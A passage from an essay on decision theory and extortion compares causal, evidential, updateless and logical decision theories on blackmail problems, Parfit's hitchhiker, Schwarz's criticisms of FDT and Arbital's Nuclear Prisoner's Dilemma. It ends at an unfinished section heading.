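The researcher will examine a copy of the agent's original code, and nothing the agent does now can change that copy, so updateless CDT treats the chance of deployment, q, as fixed. Modifying itself would cost the agent 150q, while remaining willing to pay would cost it 100q. Modification is therefore worse unless q is zero, and the agent leaves itself as it is. But the researcher can foresee this reasoning from the copy, so the researcher deploys the virus and collects $100 million.

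If the code had instead led the agent to modify itself, the researcher would have foreseen that too and left the agent alone. The agent's decision and the simulated decision must match because they come from the same code, but neither causes the other. An agent that assumes both would change together, as Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching version of UDT does, refuses and loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would turn down the modification even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained the code. The agent expects the researcher to base his prediction on a fresh run of the original program. If that run leads to refusal, the agent is safe whether or not it modifies itself. If it leads to payment, the threat will come and the agent will want to be free to pay.

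The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose someone is about to install a patch that would make it refuse. If the agent is certain that its simulated copy would avoid the patch, it is also certain that the virus will come. It then expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would pay any amount below $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure of $49 million. An agent that paid this and then paid the researcher would lose $149 million, where an agent that reasoned differently would have lost nothing. The amount depends on the agent's confidence, and if it thought the virus had only a 50% chance of coming, it would pay no more than $25 million.

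Retro Blackmail does not defeat EDT in the same way. An EDT agent that gets the chance to modify itself at step 2 does so, because modifying itself is evidence that its original code leads to modification, and so that the researcher will predict refusal. An EDT agent without that chance still pays once it has seen the virus. However, an updateless version, which judges policies before any observation, would refuse in all three problems, so the case for logical counterfactuals over updateless EDT needs other arguments.

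Soares and Fallenstein argue that conditional probability can pick up irrelevant connections. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had disrupted it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad. Similarly, an agent that is nearly sure it would pay extorters could treat refusing as a sign that it is faulty, rather than as a sign that the extorters would leave it alone.

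### The successor a CDT agent would choose

CDT agents that can see they would do better with a different way of deciding will repair themselves in some cases but not in others. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the agent can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting its own code, so CDT recommends the change. After the copying, each player treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting.

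The agent wants the same things at both times, but the answer depends on when it does the causal calculation. To stop its later self from redoing the calculation, a CDT agent at time t would turn itself into an agent that always follows the policy that looked best by causal reasoning at t. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after this new agent. The new agent performs well against predictors who examine it after t, but behaves like an ordinary CDT agent against those who rely on information from before t.

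A CDT agent would not hand over to a full logical decision theorist, even though logical decision theorists do better against both kinds of predictor, because it considers what its own act of handing over would cause rather than how well different types of agents generally do. Suppose Newcomb's predictor scanned the agent at noon and filled the boxes, and the agent can rewrite itself at one o'clock. It calculates that a successor who takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than one who takes only the opaque box, whatever the predictor has already done. So it gives its successor an exception for predictions made before one o'clock. Retro Blackmail exploits the same exception.

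Moving the starting point back far enough would remove the exception. Before writing any code, the agent's programmer could cause both the agent and the researcher's copy to refuse. A comment under Dai's post discusses a rule like this, under which an algorithm does whatever its creator would have wanted it to do for each input. An agent following that rule would refuse in Retro Blackmail, using only causal reasoning from the programmer's position.

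But this works only if the agent and the prediction have a common cause that the imagined programmer controls. Suppose an extorter has never seen the agent's code and works out what algorithm an agent of its kind would use. If he gets it right, his prediction must match the agent's decision, even though nothing the agent's programmer chose caused that prediction. So no one on the agent's side could have acted earlier to cause both the agent's refusal and the prediction of it.

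### Reputation and commitment devices

A natural objection is that people can already resist extortion without a new decision theory, for example by building a reputation. In Counterfactual Blackmail, once the virus has arrived, refusing costs the agent $50 million more than paying. An agent that expects one more extorter to demand $100 million should still refuse if doing so lowers the chance of having to pay him by more than 50 percentage points. With ten such extorters to come, the threshold falls to 5 points each. A CDT agent can do this calculation, because refusing now causes later extorters to expect refusal.

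Reputation doesn't help if nobody will learn of the refusal, or if no later extorter will come, as in Schwarz's $1 case. It can also fail when there is a series of demands. If everyone knows which demand will be the last and that the target follows CDT, they expect her to pay it. Refusing the demand before it then deters nobody, so she pays that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier demand.

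A commitment device can work even against a single extorter. Parfit discusses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily mad. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so he realises that threats are now useless. Parfit agrees that taking the drug is rational, though he denies that the man's mad acts are. A CDT agent would also take the drug, because this changes what the robber believes before the robber decides whether to go on.

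Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about. If a target is proud enough to prefer ruining an extorter to paying him, she will refuse even if she follows CDT, and extorters who know this will leave her alone. Schwarz would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others" and accept that it does badly in artificial cases such as Newcomb's problem. This works even in Retro Blackmail if the pride is in the original code, where the researcher will find it. However, a CDT agent without such pride would not acquire it to avoid blackmail there, for the same reason it turns down the patch.

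Pride also has to be very strong to prevent extortion. Suppose the agent values defying the researcher as much as it values k million dollars. It will still pay any demand below $(150 − k) million, because giving in then costs it less than the virus would. With k = 60, it would refuse to pay $100 million, but the researcher could ask for $89 million instead. The agent would refuse every demand only if k were at least 150.

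The most ambitious version of the reply replaces all these devices with one general commitment. The online essay *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* proposes that we resolve now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to doing. Someone who keeps this resolution behaves like a follower of FDT, but need not believe that a choice can alter the past or that the resulting acts are rational in themselves. The essay doesn't ultimately favor this account, but offers it to make the recommendations easier to accept.

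Retro Blackmail shows why a CDT agent would not make such a general commitment. It would commit itself with respect to predictions that its commitment can still influence, but not those based on its original code, because a commitment made now cannot change that earlier code. A reputation, a drug or a public vow has the same limitation, because each protects the target only by changing what the extorter observes. If the researcher checked the agent's current code before deploying the virus, the difficulty would disappear, because modifying itself would affect what he saw and a CDT agent would therefore do it.

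How much this matters depends on how often an extorter can predict accurately from facts that predate the target's commitment. The essay argues that people have almost nothing to fear, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would make the general commitment. That seems right for the baron, who probably knows the countess only from her behaviour. The argument is weaker for programs, because anyone with a program's original code can run it again. The essay also acknowledges that the general commitment leaves part of the problem unsolved. To decide what it would have been good to commit to, an agent facing a similar but not identical agent still has to know how the other's behaviour would differ if its own were different.

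## How logical counterfactuals make refusal the better choice

Arbital's *Logical decision theories* sums up LDT in one instruction: decide "as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." For an agent who chooses among policies, the rule in symbols is

best policy = argmax over π ∈ Π of Σ P(o | do(A = π)) U(o).

- Π is the set of policies open to the agent, and π is any one of them.
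- A is the output of the agent's decision algorithm, so "A = π" means that the algorithm outputs the policy π.
- o is a possible outcome, U(o) is its utility, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible outcomes.
- P(o | do(A = π)) is the probability of o in a hypothetical world where the algorithm outputs π.
- "argmax" picks the policy with the highest total.

The agent then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what she has observed.

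The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with arrows showing what depends on what. To evaluate do(X = v), one sets X to v, recomputes everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest alone. In CDT, X is the agent's physical act, so changing X leaves an earlier prediction unchanged. In FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of LDT, X is the output of the agent's decision function, and arrows lead from it to both the act and the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a more general operator that could describe a world in which any given logical sentence was true, but nobody knows how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph.

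Their main formula is for choosing a single act rather than a policy, though they prefer the policy version and expect the two to differ only in some problems with several agents. A CDT agent who receives a threatening letter stops considering worlds in which no letter came. In both versions of FDT, the agent uses the letter only to identify which output she is choosing, namely her response to a letter, and still considers worlds in which none came.

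### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this method to a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. An extorter has information that incriminates both him and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program he can't stop it, and the target can stop it only by sending him $1,000 within 24 hours. The program also sends her a letter demanding the money. The extorter can perfectly predict how she would respond to the letter, and he starts the program only if he predicts that she would pay.

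Only her response to the letter matters, so she has two policies to compare:

1. Suppose her algorithm outputs "pay". The extorter's prediction matches this output, so he starts the program. The letter comes, she pays, and she loses $1,000.
2. Suppose her algorithm outputs "refuse". The extorter predicts this and does not start the program. No letter comes, and she loses nothing.

Because the predictor is perfect, each policy leads to a single outcome with probability 1. Refusing has the higher utility, so an FDT agent refuses. The table compares this with the calculation CDT and EDT agents make after the letter arrives.

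| Theory | If she pays | If she refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | Program is running, she loses $1,000 | Program is running, she loses $1,000,000 | Pay |
| FDT | Program is running, she loses $1,000 | Program never starts, she loses nothing | Refuse |

The theories agree about paying and disagree only about what to imagine when she considers refusing. FDT evaluates refusing by imagining a world in which no one makes a demand of her. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this can't be what would happen if she refused, because she can refuse only if someone has made a demand. He recommends supposing only that FDT outputs "refuse" for this problem, not that anyone actually refuses. The formula above already does this, because "do" applies to the algorithm's output and not to the act.

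When an FDT agent supposes a different output, she holds fixed some things that are correlated with her choice. In Evidential Blackmail, where the researcher's message reveals something about a possible scandal, she supposes that her output affects whether the message comes but not whether there is a scandal, so she refuses to pay. A CDT agent also refuses, but the two would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The FDT agent thinks the message would not have come, while the CDT agent thinks it would still have come, which means that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

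### When the extorter makes mistakes

If the extorter in Mechanical Blackmail really is a perfect predictor, no FDT agent ever receives his letter. For an extorter who makes mistakes, the earlier calculation for Counterfactual Blackmail generalises. Let d be the demand, D the damage if the target refuses, and e the probability that the extorter threatens someone whose policy is to refuse. If he always threatens payers, paying costs d and refusing costs eD on average, so refusing is the better policy if

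e < d/D.

In Mechanical Blackmail, d/D is 1,000/1,000,000, so refusing is better as long as the extorter mistakenly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. Their FDT agent refuses even after she receives the letter and knows that the extorter has misjudged her. They write that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but they probably meant 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

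The extorter may also overlook some people who would pay. If he threatens each payer with probability p, paying costs pd on average, and refusing is better if e < pd/D. With p at 90% and e at 0.09%, both policies cost $900. If he threatens people at random, e equals p, and refusing is better only if the demand exceeds the damage. An FDT agent therefore doesn't always refuse. She refuses when the extorter is good enough at telling refusers from payers, and he has to be better at it when the demand is smaller relative to the damage. If the error rate is 0.09% and the extorter threatens every payer, she would pay any demand below $900.

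An extorter has his own reason to avoid mistakes, since in Mechanical Blackmail each refuser he threatens costs him $1,000,000. If half of his potential targets are refusers and he mistakenly threatens a fraction e of them, then for each pair of one payer and one refuser he gains $1,000 and loses e × $1,000,000 on average. He therefore profits only if e is below 0.1%, and at any such rate refusing is also the better policy for his targets. But if only one potential target in ten is a refuser, he gains $9,000 from the other nine and profits at any rate below 0.9%. At an error rate of 0.5%, he would then make money, and a target would do better to pay him.

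These calculations treat e as a fact about the extorter's skill. If he could choose e, knowing how targets would respond, the inequality would not determine what the targets should do.

### A proof search in Retro Blackmail

The FDT calculation relies on a graph, and someone has to know to draw the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that needs no graph. It represents the environment as a program, E(), which runs the agent's program, A(), and returns an outcome. They apply it to Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts from a copy of the agent's original code, and for simplicity they omit the agent's chance to modify itself. The environment can then take this form, with outcomes in millions of dollars:

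```
prediction = A()
if prediction is Refuse, return 0
action = A()
if action is Pay, return -100
return -150
```

A causal reasoner holds the prediction on the first line fixed and varies the action on the third. If the prediction is Pay, the reasoner compares −100 with −150 and pays. But both lines run the same program, so they must give the same result, and E() can never reach its last line.

The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst: 0, −100, −150. For each outcome, it goes through the policies and checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that if A() outputs that policy, E() returns that outcome. It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof. If it finds no proof for any combination, it returns the policy that comes first alphabetically. In Retro Blackmail, it runs as follows:

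1. It tries outcome 0 with the policy Pay. If A() outputs Pay, the researcher predicts payment and deploys the virus, and E() returns −100. There is no proof that E() returns 0.
2. It tries outcome 0 with the policy Refuse. If A() outputs Refuse, the researcher predicts refusal, and E() returns 0 on its second line. There is a proof of this, so the algorithm returns Refuse and stops.

If the search had continued, it would have found a proof connecting Pay with −100, but none connecting either policy with −150, the outcome that a causal reasoner pays to avoid. Nobody has to tell the algorithm where the researcher's copy is, because any proof about E() must account for every use of A(). The procedure defines the best policy but is not a practical method, since no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. It can also go wrong when an agent can prove what it will not do.

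### Does a target need logical counterfactuals?

Both calculations support a more general argument that resisting extortion requires logical counterfactuals:

1. Whether the extorter makes a threat depends on his prediction of what the target's algorithm will output.
2. This dependence need not be causal.
3. A rational target takes the dependence into account even after she has seen the threat.
4. Only a logical counterfactual takes it into account.
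5. Therefore, a rational target needs logical counterfactuals.

The argument for refusal applies only to extorters whose threats depend on a prediction of what the target herself would decide, and not all extorters make threats this way. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. Two calculators working out the same sum will agree because they compute the same function. But if both happen to be pink, the second would still have been pink had the first been green. Suppose an extorter threatens everyone in a town because people there have usually paid. One resident's policy makes no difference to whether he threatens her, unless her neighbours reason as she does. If they don't, an FDT agent in her position would pay him when the demand was less than the damage.

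Retro Blackmail shows that the dependence need not be causal, since updateless CDT pays in that problem even though it refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more extreme example, in which humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe independently discover arithmetic and build calculators. The calculators agree on every sum without any shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output in both senses. An agent who uses subjunctive dependence therefore still takes ordinary causes into account. The dependence can also be causal, however. If an extorter examines the target as she is now, a causal evaluation of her policies is enough.

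Most of the controversy is about whether the dependence still matters once the target has seen the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does, because CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a way to commit themselves to refusing before the extorter makes his prediction. They reason that if making this commitment is rational, so is acting predictably as if one had made it, which requires neither foresight nor payment. They add that the correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use, which CDT does not do when its followers expect future extortion. An FDT agent holding the letter does not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because she expects that agents who would switch receive more threats. But some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rationality can require different things at different times, so they do not think that wanting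 to bind one's later self reveals a flaw in the theory.

Parfit's hitchhiker problem supports the premise because many people's intuitions favour following the policy in this case. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents would keep the money, and the driver usually leaves them behind. If he is wrong 1% of the time both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't, a policy of paying loses $10,990 on average and a policy of not paying loses $990,000.

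Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, even though she has already been rescued, just as the extorter has already decided to send his letter when his target chooses whether to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one reason may be moral, since not paying would betray someone who saved her life. That makes the case weaker evidence about threats, because the target owes the extorter nothing.

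Logical counterfactuals are not the only way to make refusal the better choice. The table below compares how agents following several theories respond to the demands in the blackmail problems.

| Theory | Counterfactual or Mechanical Blackmail | Retro Blackmail | Evidential Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT | Pays | Pays, unless it can modify itself first | Pays |
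| Updateless CDT | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| LDT, choosing policies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Updateless EDT gives the same answers as LDT here, using only the correlation between the agent's policy and the prediction. Its critics reply that this depends on what the agent believes about herself. Suppose a target of Mechanical Blackmail is almost certain she would pay. She thinks she would refuse only if her reasoning had a fault that would cost $2,000 to fix. She expects to lose $2,000 conditional on refusing and $1,000 conditional on paying, so she pays, as she predicted. An FDT agent can suppose that her algorithm outputs refusal without also supposing a fault, so she refuses.

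A defender of EDT could answer that a sensible agent would never acquire such beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an EDT agent who is certain she will pay can't evaluate refusing, because she gives it probability zero. Schwarz replies that many writers since Kolmogorov have denied that probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Even if they were, he sees no reason to treat an undefined value as lower than every number.

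The two approaches may converge. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some supporters of FDT hope to replace "do" with ordinary probability conditioned on the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent would still need to know how likely each prediction would be if her algorithm produced an output that it does not actually produce.

Schwarz also asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, since such agents can exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor has predicted the function she actually uses, so she would also have to suppose that this function behaves differently. This reply is convincing if the extorter worked out her algorithm without examining her, because making her a different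 kind of agent would not change what he worked out. It is less convincing if he read her code, because he would have read different code if she were a different kind of agent. Most cases therefore require only some way of connecting the agent's policy with the prediction. Logical counterfactuals provide that connection even where there is no causal link and the agent's beliefs about herself are misleading.

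### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts, applies to FDT too. In one version of the objection, predictors simply reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Those rewards would not show that the theory was any good. They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because it responds to what people will do, not how they decide. Likewise, the extorter in Mechanical Blackmail leaves alone anyone who would refuse, whether she follows FDT or is just too proud to pay.

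Parfit can accept this and still say refusing is irrational. But a target can't use his distinction to get the benefits of both policies. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can have the protective disposition and then pay, because someone who would pay when threatened never had the disposition.

Parfit's example differs because the man who demands a coconut is having a momentary lapse, and no disposition of the target could have deterred him. In the calculation above, such lapses count towards e, the rate at which refusers receive threats. If the target can recognise a genuine lapse, her best policy may be to hand over the coconut then and refuse otherwise, so LDT may support Parfit's conclusion about the coconut. This policy stops working if other extorters can fake a lapse.

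### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations "insane" in cases such as when a person can avoid ruin by paying $1. He also disputes the main evidence for the theory, that its followers do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes people who never receive a letter.

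Suppose there are ten million payers and ten million refusers, the demand is $1, and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer threatens every payer and, by mistake, one refuser. The payers lose $10 million in total, and the refusers lose $1 million, all of it borne by one person. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two totals, whereas Schwarz asks what that one person should do.

Schwarz accepts that the totals would matter to an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. To test rationality, he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. In the comments on his essay, he concedes that he can't prove this is the better test.

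Another comment on *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply by a reader called dxu, who argued that the person holding the letter might exist only in a hypothetical situation that the blackmailer considers when he makes his prediction. If she refuses, dxu reasoned, she is probably in the hypothetical situation, since the blackmailer rarely threatens real people who refuse. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

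Schwarz's answer is convincing if the blackmailer predicts from notes or from general knowledge of the target's character, because then there is no simulated copy she might be. But if he runs a simulation so detailed that she can't tell whether she is in it, even a CDT agent may have reason to refuse. If she is in the simulation, her refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real target alone, which is a reason to refuse if she cares about the real target.

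Schwarz also describes a case called Procreation, in which a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have a child. A CDT agent in his position would not have one and would have a much better life.

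The man in Procreation reasons like a target who refuses a threat. Each acts for the sake of something already settled, the man for his own existence and the target for the absence of a letter. But the benefit of refusing threats is easier to measure, because potential targets exist under either policy and we can compare their average losses. In Procreation, the policy also affects who exists, and Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. The case is therefore more of a problem for FDT as a general theory than for the policy of refusing threats.

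Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes, for example, problems in which someone ruins FDT agents whatever they do. However, Schwarz points out that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair by the same definition, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. They could say the same of Mechanical Blackmail, where the outcome also depends on whether the program is already running. Whether a problem counts as fair therefore depends on what one takes the agent's behaviour to affect, and the theories disagree about that. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness.

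### A theory of commitment

People who accept the policy of refusing but not Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the act can treat the approach as a theory of commitment rather than of choice. Decision theory is then about which act is rational now, and commitment theory is about which acts to bind one's later self to, even if they will be irrational when the time comes. This idea underlies the general commitment discussed earlier, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to doing. A target who has made that commitment refuses out of loyalty to her past self.

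This approach replaces the disputed third premise with the weaker claim that a target should commit herself to refusing before she sees a threat. Parfit and Schwarz can accept this claim, at least where the commitment can influence the prediction.

The commitments can be as demanding as FDT's recommendations. In a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb if a predictor foresaw that she would take the right box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb in the left box, and taking that box would burn her to death.

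The threshold derived for threats applies here too, with the cleaning as d and death as D. Unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, taking the left box is the better policy, and both FDT and the general commitment require her to take it and die. On the commitment reading, however, she dies because she kept a resolution that was sensible when she made it, and nobody has to say that taking the left box is now the rational choice.

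The two readings lead to different advice for someone who has never made such a commitment. Suppose a target first thinks about extortion when she opens the letter in Mechanical Blackmail. If the only reason to refuse is to keep an earlier resolution, she should pay, because she never made one. Under LDT, she should refuse if the extorter would have foreseen her refusal. A supporter of the commitment reading could reply that she should do what she would have committed to if she had thought about extortion earlier. But that reply no longer depends on an actual resolution, which makes it a version of LDT.

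## How a better predictor can still extort a logical reasoner

An LDT agent refuses a threat because she expects her refusal to keep the extorter from making it. This works if the extorter foresees her refusal and therefore leaves her alone. But he may also foresee how she will reason about his plans, and choose a plan that leads her to pay.

### The baron's four tactics

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron chooses among four tactics, each specifying what he does if the countess pays and what he does if she doesn't. She can only pay or not pay. The table shows how she would reply to each tactic, using the original payoffs.

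| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anti-blackmail" | He reveals, she gets −110 | He stays silent, she gets 0 | Not pay | (0, 0) |
| "Blabbermouth" | He reveals, she gets −110 | He reveals, she gets −100 | Not pay | (−100, −100) |
| "Not-a-word" | He stays silent, she gets −10 | He stays silent, she gets 0 | Not pay | (0, 0) |
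| "Blackmail" | He stays silent, she gets −10 | He reveals, she gets −100 | Pay | (10, −10) |

Only "Blackmail" makes paying the better option for her. It gives the baron 10, and the other tactics give him 0 or −100, so he chooses it.

The essay avoids an endless regress of each party predicting the other's predictions by writing the two parties as programs with different tasks. The baron's program tries each tactic, runs the countess's program to see how she would reply if she believed he was using it, and keeps the one with the best result for him. The countess's program determines his tactic, by running his program if necessary, and then picks the better act, treating that tactic as fixed.

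Yudkowsky's name for the baron's position is a "superior epistemic vantage". One party has it over another when three conditions hold:

1. He chooses among plans that depend on what she does, while she chooses only among simple acts.
2. She treats his plan as a fixed fact that she cannot influence.
3. He knows that she treats it this way.

In the essay's model, each has the other's source code, and the countess works out his tactic correctly, although the name suggests that he knows more than she does. She can even consider what would happen if he chose differently, as long as both know that doing so will not affect her decision. His advantage is that only he adapts his plan to the other's.

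Two agents cannot have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's plan as fixed while making their own depend on it. But a third party can have it over the baron. In the essay, the countess's brother, an archduke, promises to shoot the baron if he uses "blackmail" or "blabbermouth". If the baron treats that promise as fixed, he chooses one of the other two tactics and the countess keeps her money.

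The countess could also protect herself by choosing a policy that covers all four tactics. If she never pays, the baron gets 0, −100, 0 and −100 from the tactics in the order listed, so he has no reason to use "blackmail". An LDT agent chooses this policy against a baron who tries out tactics and accepts the answers he gets. To extort the countess, he needs a plan that depends on her policy as well as her act.

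### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Arbital's introduction to LDT for economists describes such a plan. Its example, the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, adds a third option, Nuke, to the usual choice between cooperating and defecting. If either player chooses Nuke, both lose $100. The following table combines this with the payoffs Arbital uses for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in dollars.

| (first player, second player) | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second nukes |
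|---|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | (−100, −100) |
| First defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (−100, −100) |
| First nukes | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) |

In the first version, a CDT agent moves first and an LDT agent sees the move before replying. The CDT agent can predict the LDT agent's policy, which assigns one of three replies to each of three possible moves, so there are 27 policies. The LDT agent chooses the policy that will get it the highest payoff, which is "defect if the first player cooperates, otherwise nuke". The CDT agent then gets 0 if it cooperates and −100 if it does anything else, so it cooperates. The LDT agent gets 3, the highest payoff in the game.

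If the second player had also followed CDT, it would have defected whatever the first player did. The first player would then have defected too, and each would have received 1. The LDT agent's policy is extortion by the test used earlier, because the agent would lose 100 by nuking and would have no reason to nuke a player it expected to ignore the threat. LDT does not favour fair dealing as such, since the same calculation that leads an agent to refuse threats also leads it to threaten anyone who will give in.

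A similar policy without the nuclear option is only a hard bargain. In Arbital's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an LDT agent offers to cooperate in two rounds out of three if the CDT agent cooperates in all of them, and threatens to defect forever if the CDT agent defects once. The CDT agent accepts because it gets 4 every three rounds by accepting and 3 by refusing, while the LDT agent gets 7. The split is uneven, but both do better than they would by always defecting. In the nuclear version, the CDT agent ends up with 0, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

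Arbital then makes the LDT agent the target of a cleverer player, who has found a way to work out its policy. The cleverer player's program amounts to this:

```
policy = the LDT agent's policy
if policy is "cooperate whatever happens", return Defect
return Nuke
```

The LDT agent predicts this program's output for each of its 27 policies. Cooperating unconditionally gives the agent 0, because the cleverer player defects, and each of the other 26 policies gives it −100. The LDT formula selects the policy with the highest expected utility, so the agent cooperates unconditionally and the cleverer player gets 3. The proof-searching version of UDT also cooperates unconditionally. It searches for a policy that provably leads to 3, then 2, then 1, finds none, and chooses the one that provably leads to 0.

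The cleverer player has chosen to threaten every refuser, so the error rate e from the previous section equals 1. Refusing is then the worse policy whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. An extorter who made mistakes this often would lose heavily if some of his targets refused. But if every target uses the formula, none refuses, and he loses nothing by following the rule.

The LDT agent cannot dismiss the threat as a bluff. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener's problem is to make his threat plausible enough. Some game theorists use solution concepts that exclude empty threats. For example, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, define a "threat-free Nash equilibrium" for players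 with limited computing power. But the cleverer player's threat is not empty, because the program really would output Nuke, and the LDT agent has worked this out correctly.

The cleverer player must be very confident that the other will surrender. Compared with mutual defection, which gives each player 1, a successful threat raises his payoff by 2 and a failed one lowers it by 101. The threat is worth making only if the chance of surrender exceeds 101 in 103, or about 98%. He can be this confident against an agent that uses the LDT formula, because anyone who knows that the agent uses it can work out that the agent will surrender.

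A CDT agent in the LDT agent's place would escape this particular threat, provided it couldn't bind itself before the prediction. It sees no connection between its choice and the prediction, so it would defect whatever the cleverer player did. The cleverer player would foresee this and gain nothing by adopting the rule, so both would defect and get 1. The LDT agent gets 0 because it takes the prediction into account, which usually gives it an advantage over CDT.

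### What the formula holds fixed

The fault is easier to see if we separate the extorter's rule from the output it produces. Call the rule R. It assigns an output R(π) to each policy π that the target might have. Call the target's decision procedure F. When she knows the rule, the LDT formula amounts to

F(R) = argmax over π of U(π, R(π)),

where U is the target's utility. She considers each policy, works out how the extorter would respond to it under R, and picks the policy with the best result. The extorter's output varies with her policy, but R stays the same throughout.

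The extorter chose R by working out how F would respond to each rule he might adopt, then picking the rule that was best for him. The rule "nuke anything except unconditional cooperation" gives him 3 because F responds by surrendering. If F defected in response, the rule would give him −100, so he would not adopt it.

The target surrenders because she compares 0 with −100, although she would not face the −100 if the extorter had expected her procedure to refuse. She should compare 0 with what she would get if he had not adopted the rule, which is 1 if they both defect and 2 if they both cooperate. The LDT agent is repeating the countess's mistake at a higher level. She takes the extorter's rule as given when she compares surrender with destruction, just as the countess takes the baron's threat as given when she compares paying with exposure.

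| What the target varies | What she holds fixed | Who can extort her |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | The threat | Someone who predicts how she responds to threats |
| Her policy | The extorter's rule | Someone who predicts how she responds to rules |
| Her responses to rules | The extorter's way of choosing rules | Someone who predicts how she responds to ways of choosing rules |

Choosing policies instead of acts is meant to keep the sight of a threat from changing the LDT agent's mind, but it does not prevent this kind of mistake. She learns the extorter's rule by simulating him, not by observing it, and the formula treats the results of her own calculations as settled facts.

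If the counterfactual also varied the rule, the target would have to work out which rule the extorter would have adopted if her procedure F had responded to R with a refusal. She would suppose that F refuses and then reconsider the extorter's choice of rule. If he chose R because he expected surrender, he would now choose a different rule. If he would have chosen R anyway, perhaps because someone built him to use it, refusing would still cost her $100.

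Suppose that with probability r he would use the rule even against a target who refuses it, and that otherwise they both defect. Refusing is then worth (1 − r) × 1 + r × (−100) = 1 − 101r on average, and surrendering is worth 0. She should refuse if r is below 1/101, or about 1%. This calculation has the same form as the earlier one with e, but r is harder to observe. Records of past threats may show how often an extorter misjudges people, but they provide little evidence about which rule he would have used against a different decision procedure.

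The extorter can respond by setting r to 1, which means adopting a further plan to use R even against targets who would refuse it. The target can then ask whether he made that plan only because he expected her to yield to it, and the extorter can plan for that too. The LDT formula doesn't determine where this sequence should stop. The extorter can also make the same argument about the target, that she refuses only because she expects a refusal to make him drop his rule. The missing counterfactual would have to specify which procedure adapts to which when each is a response to the other.

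### Why the target cannot ignore all such rules

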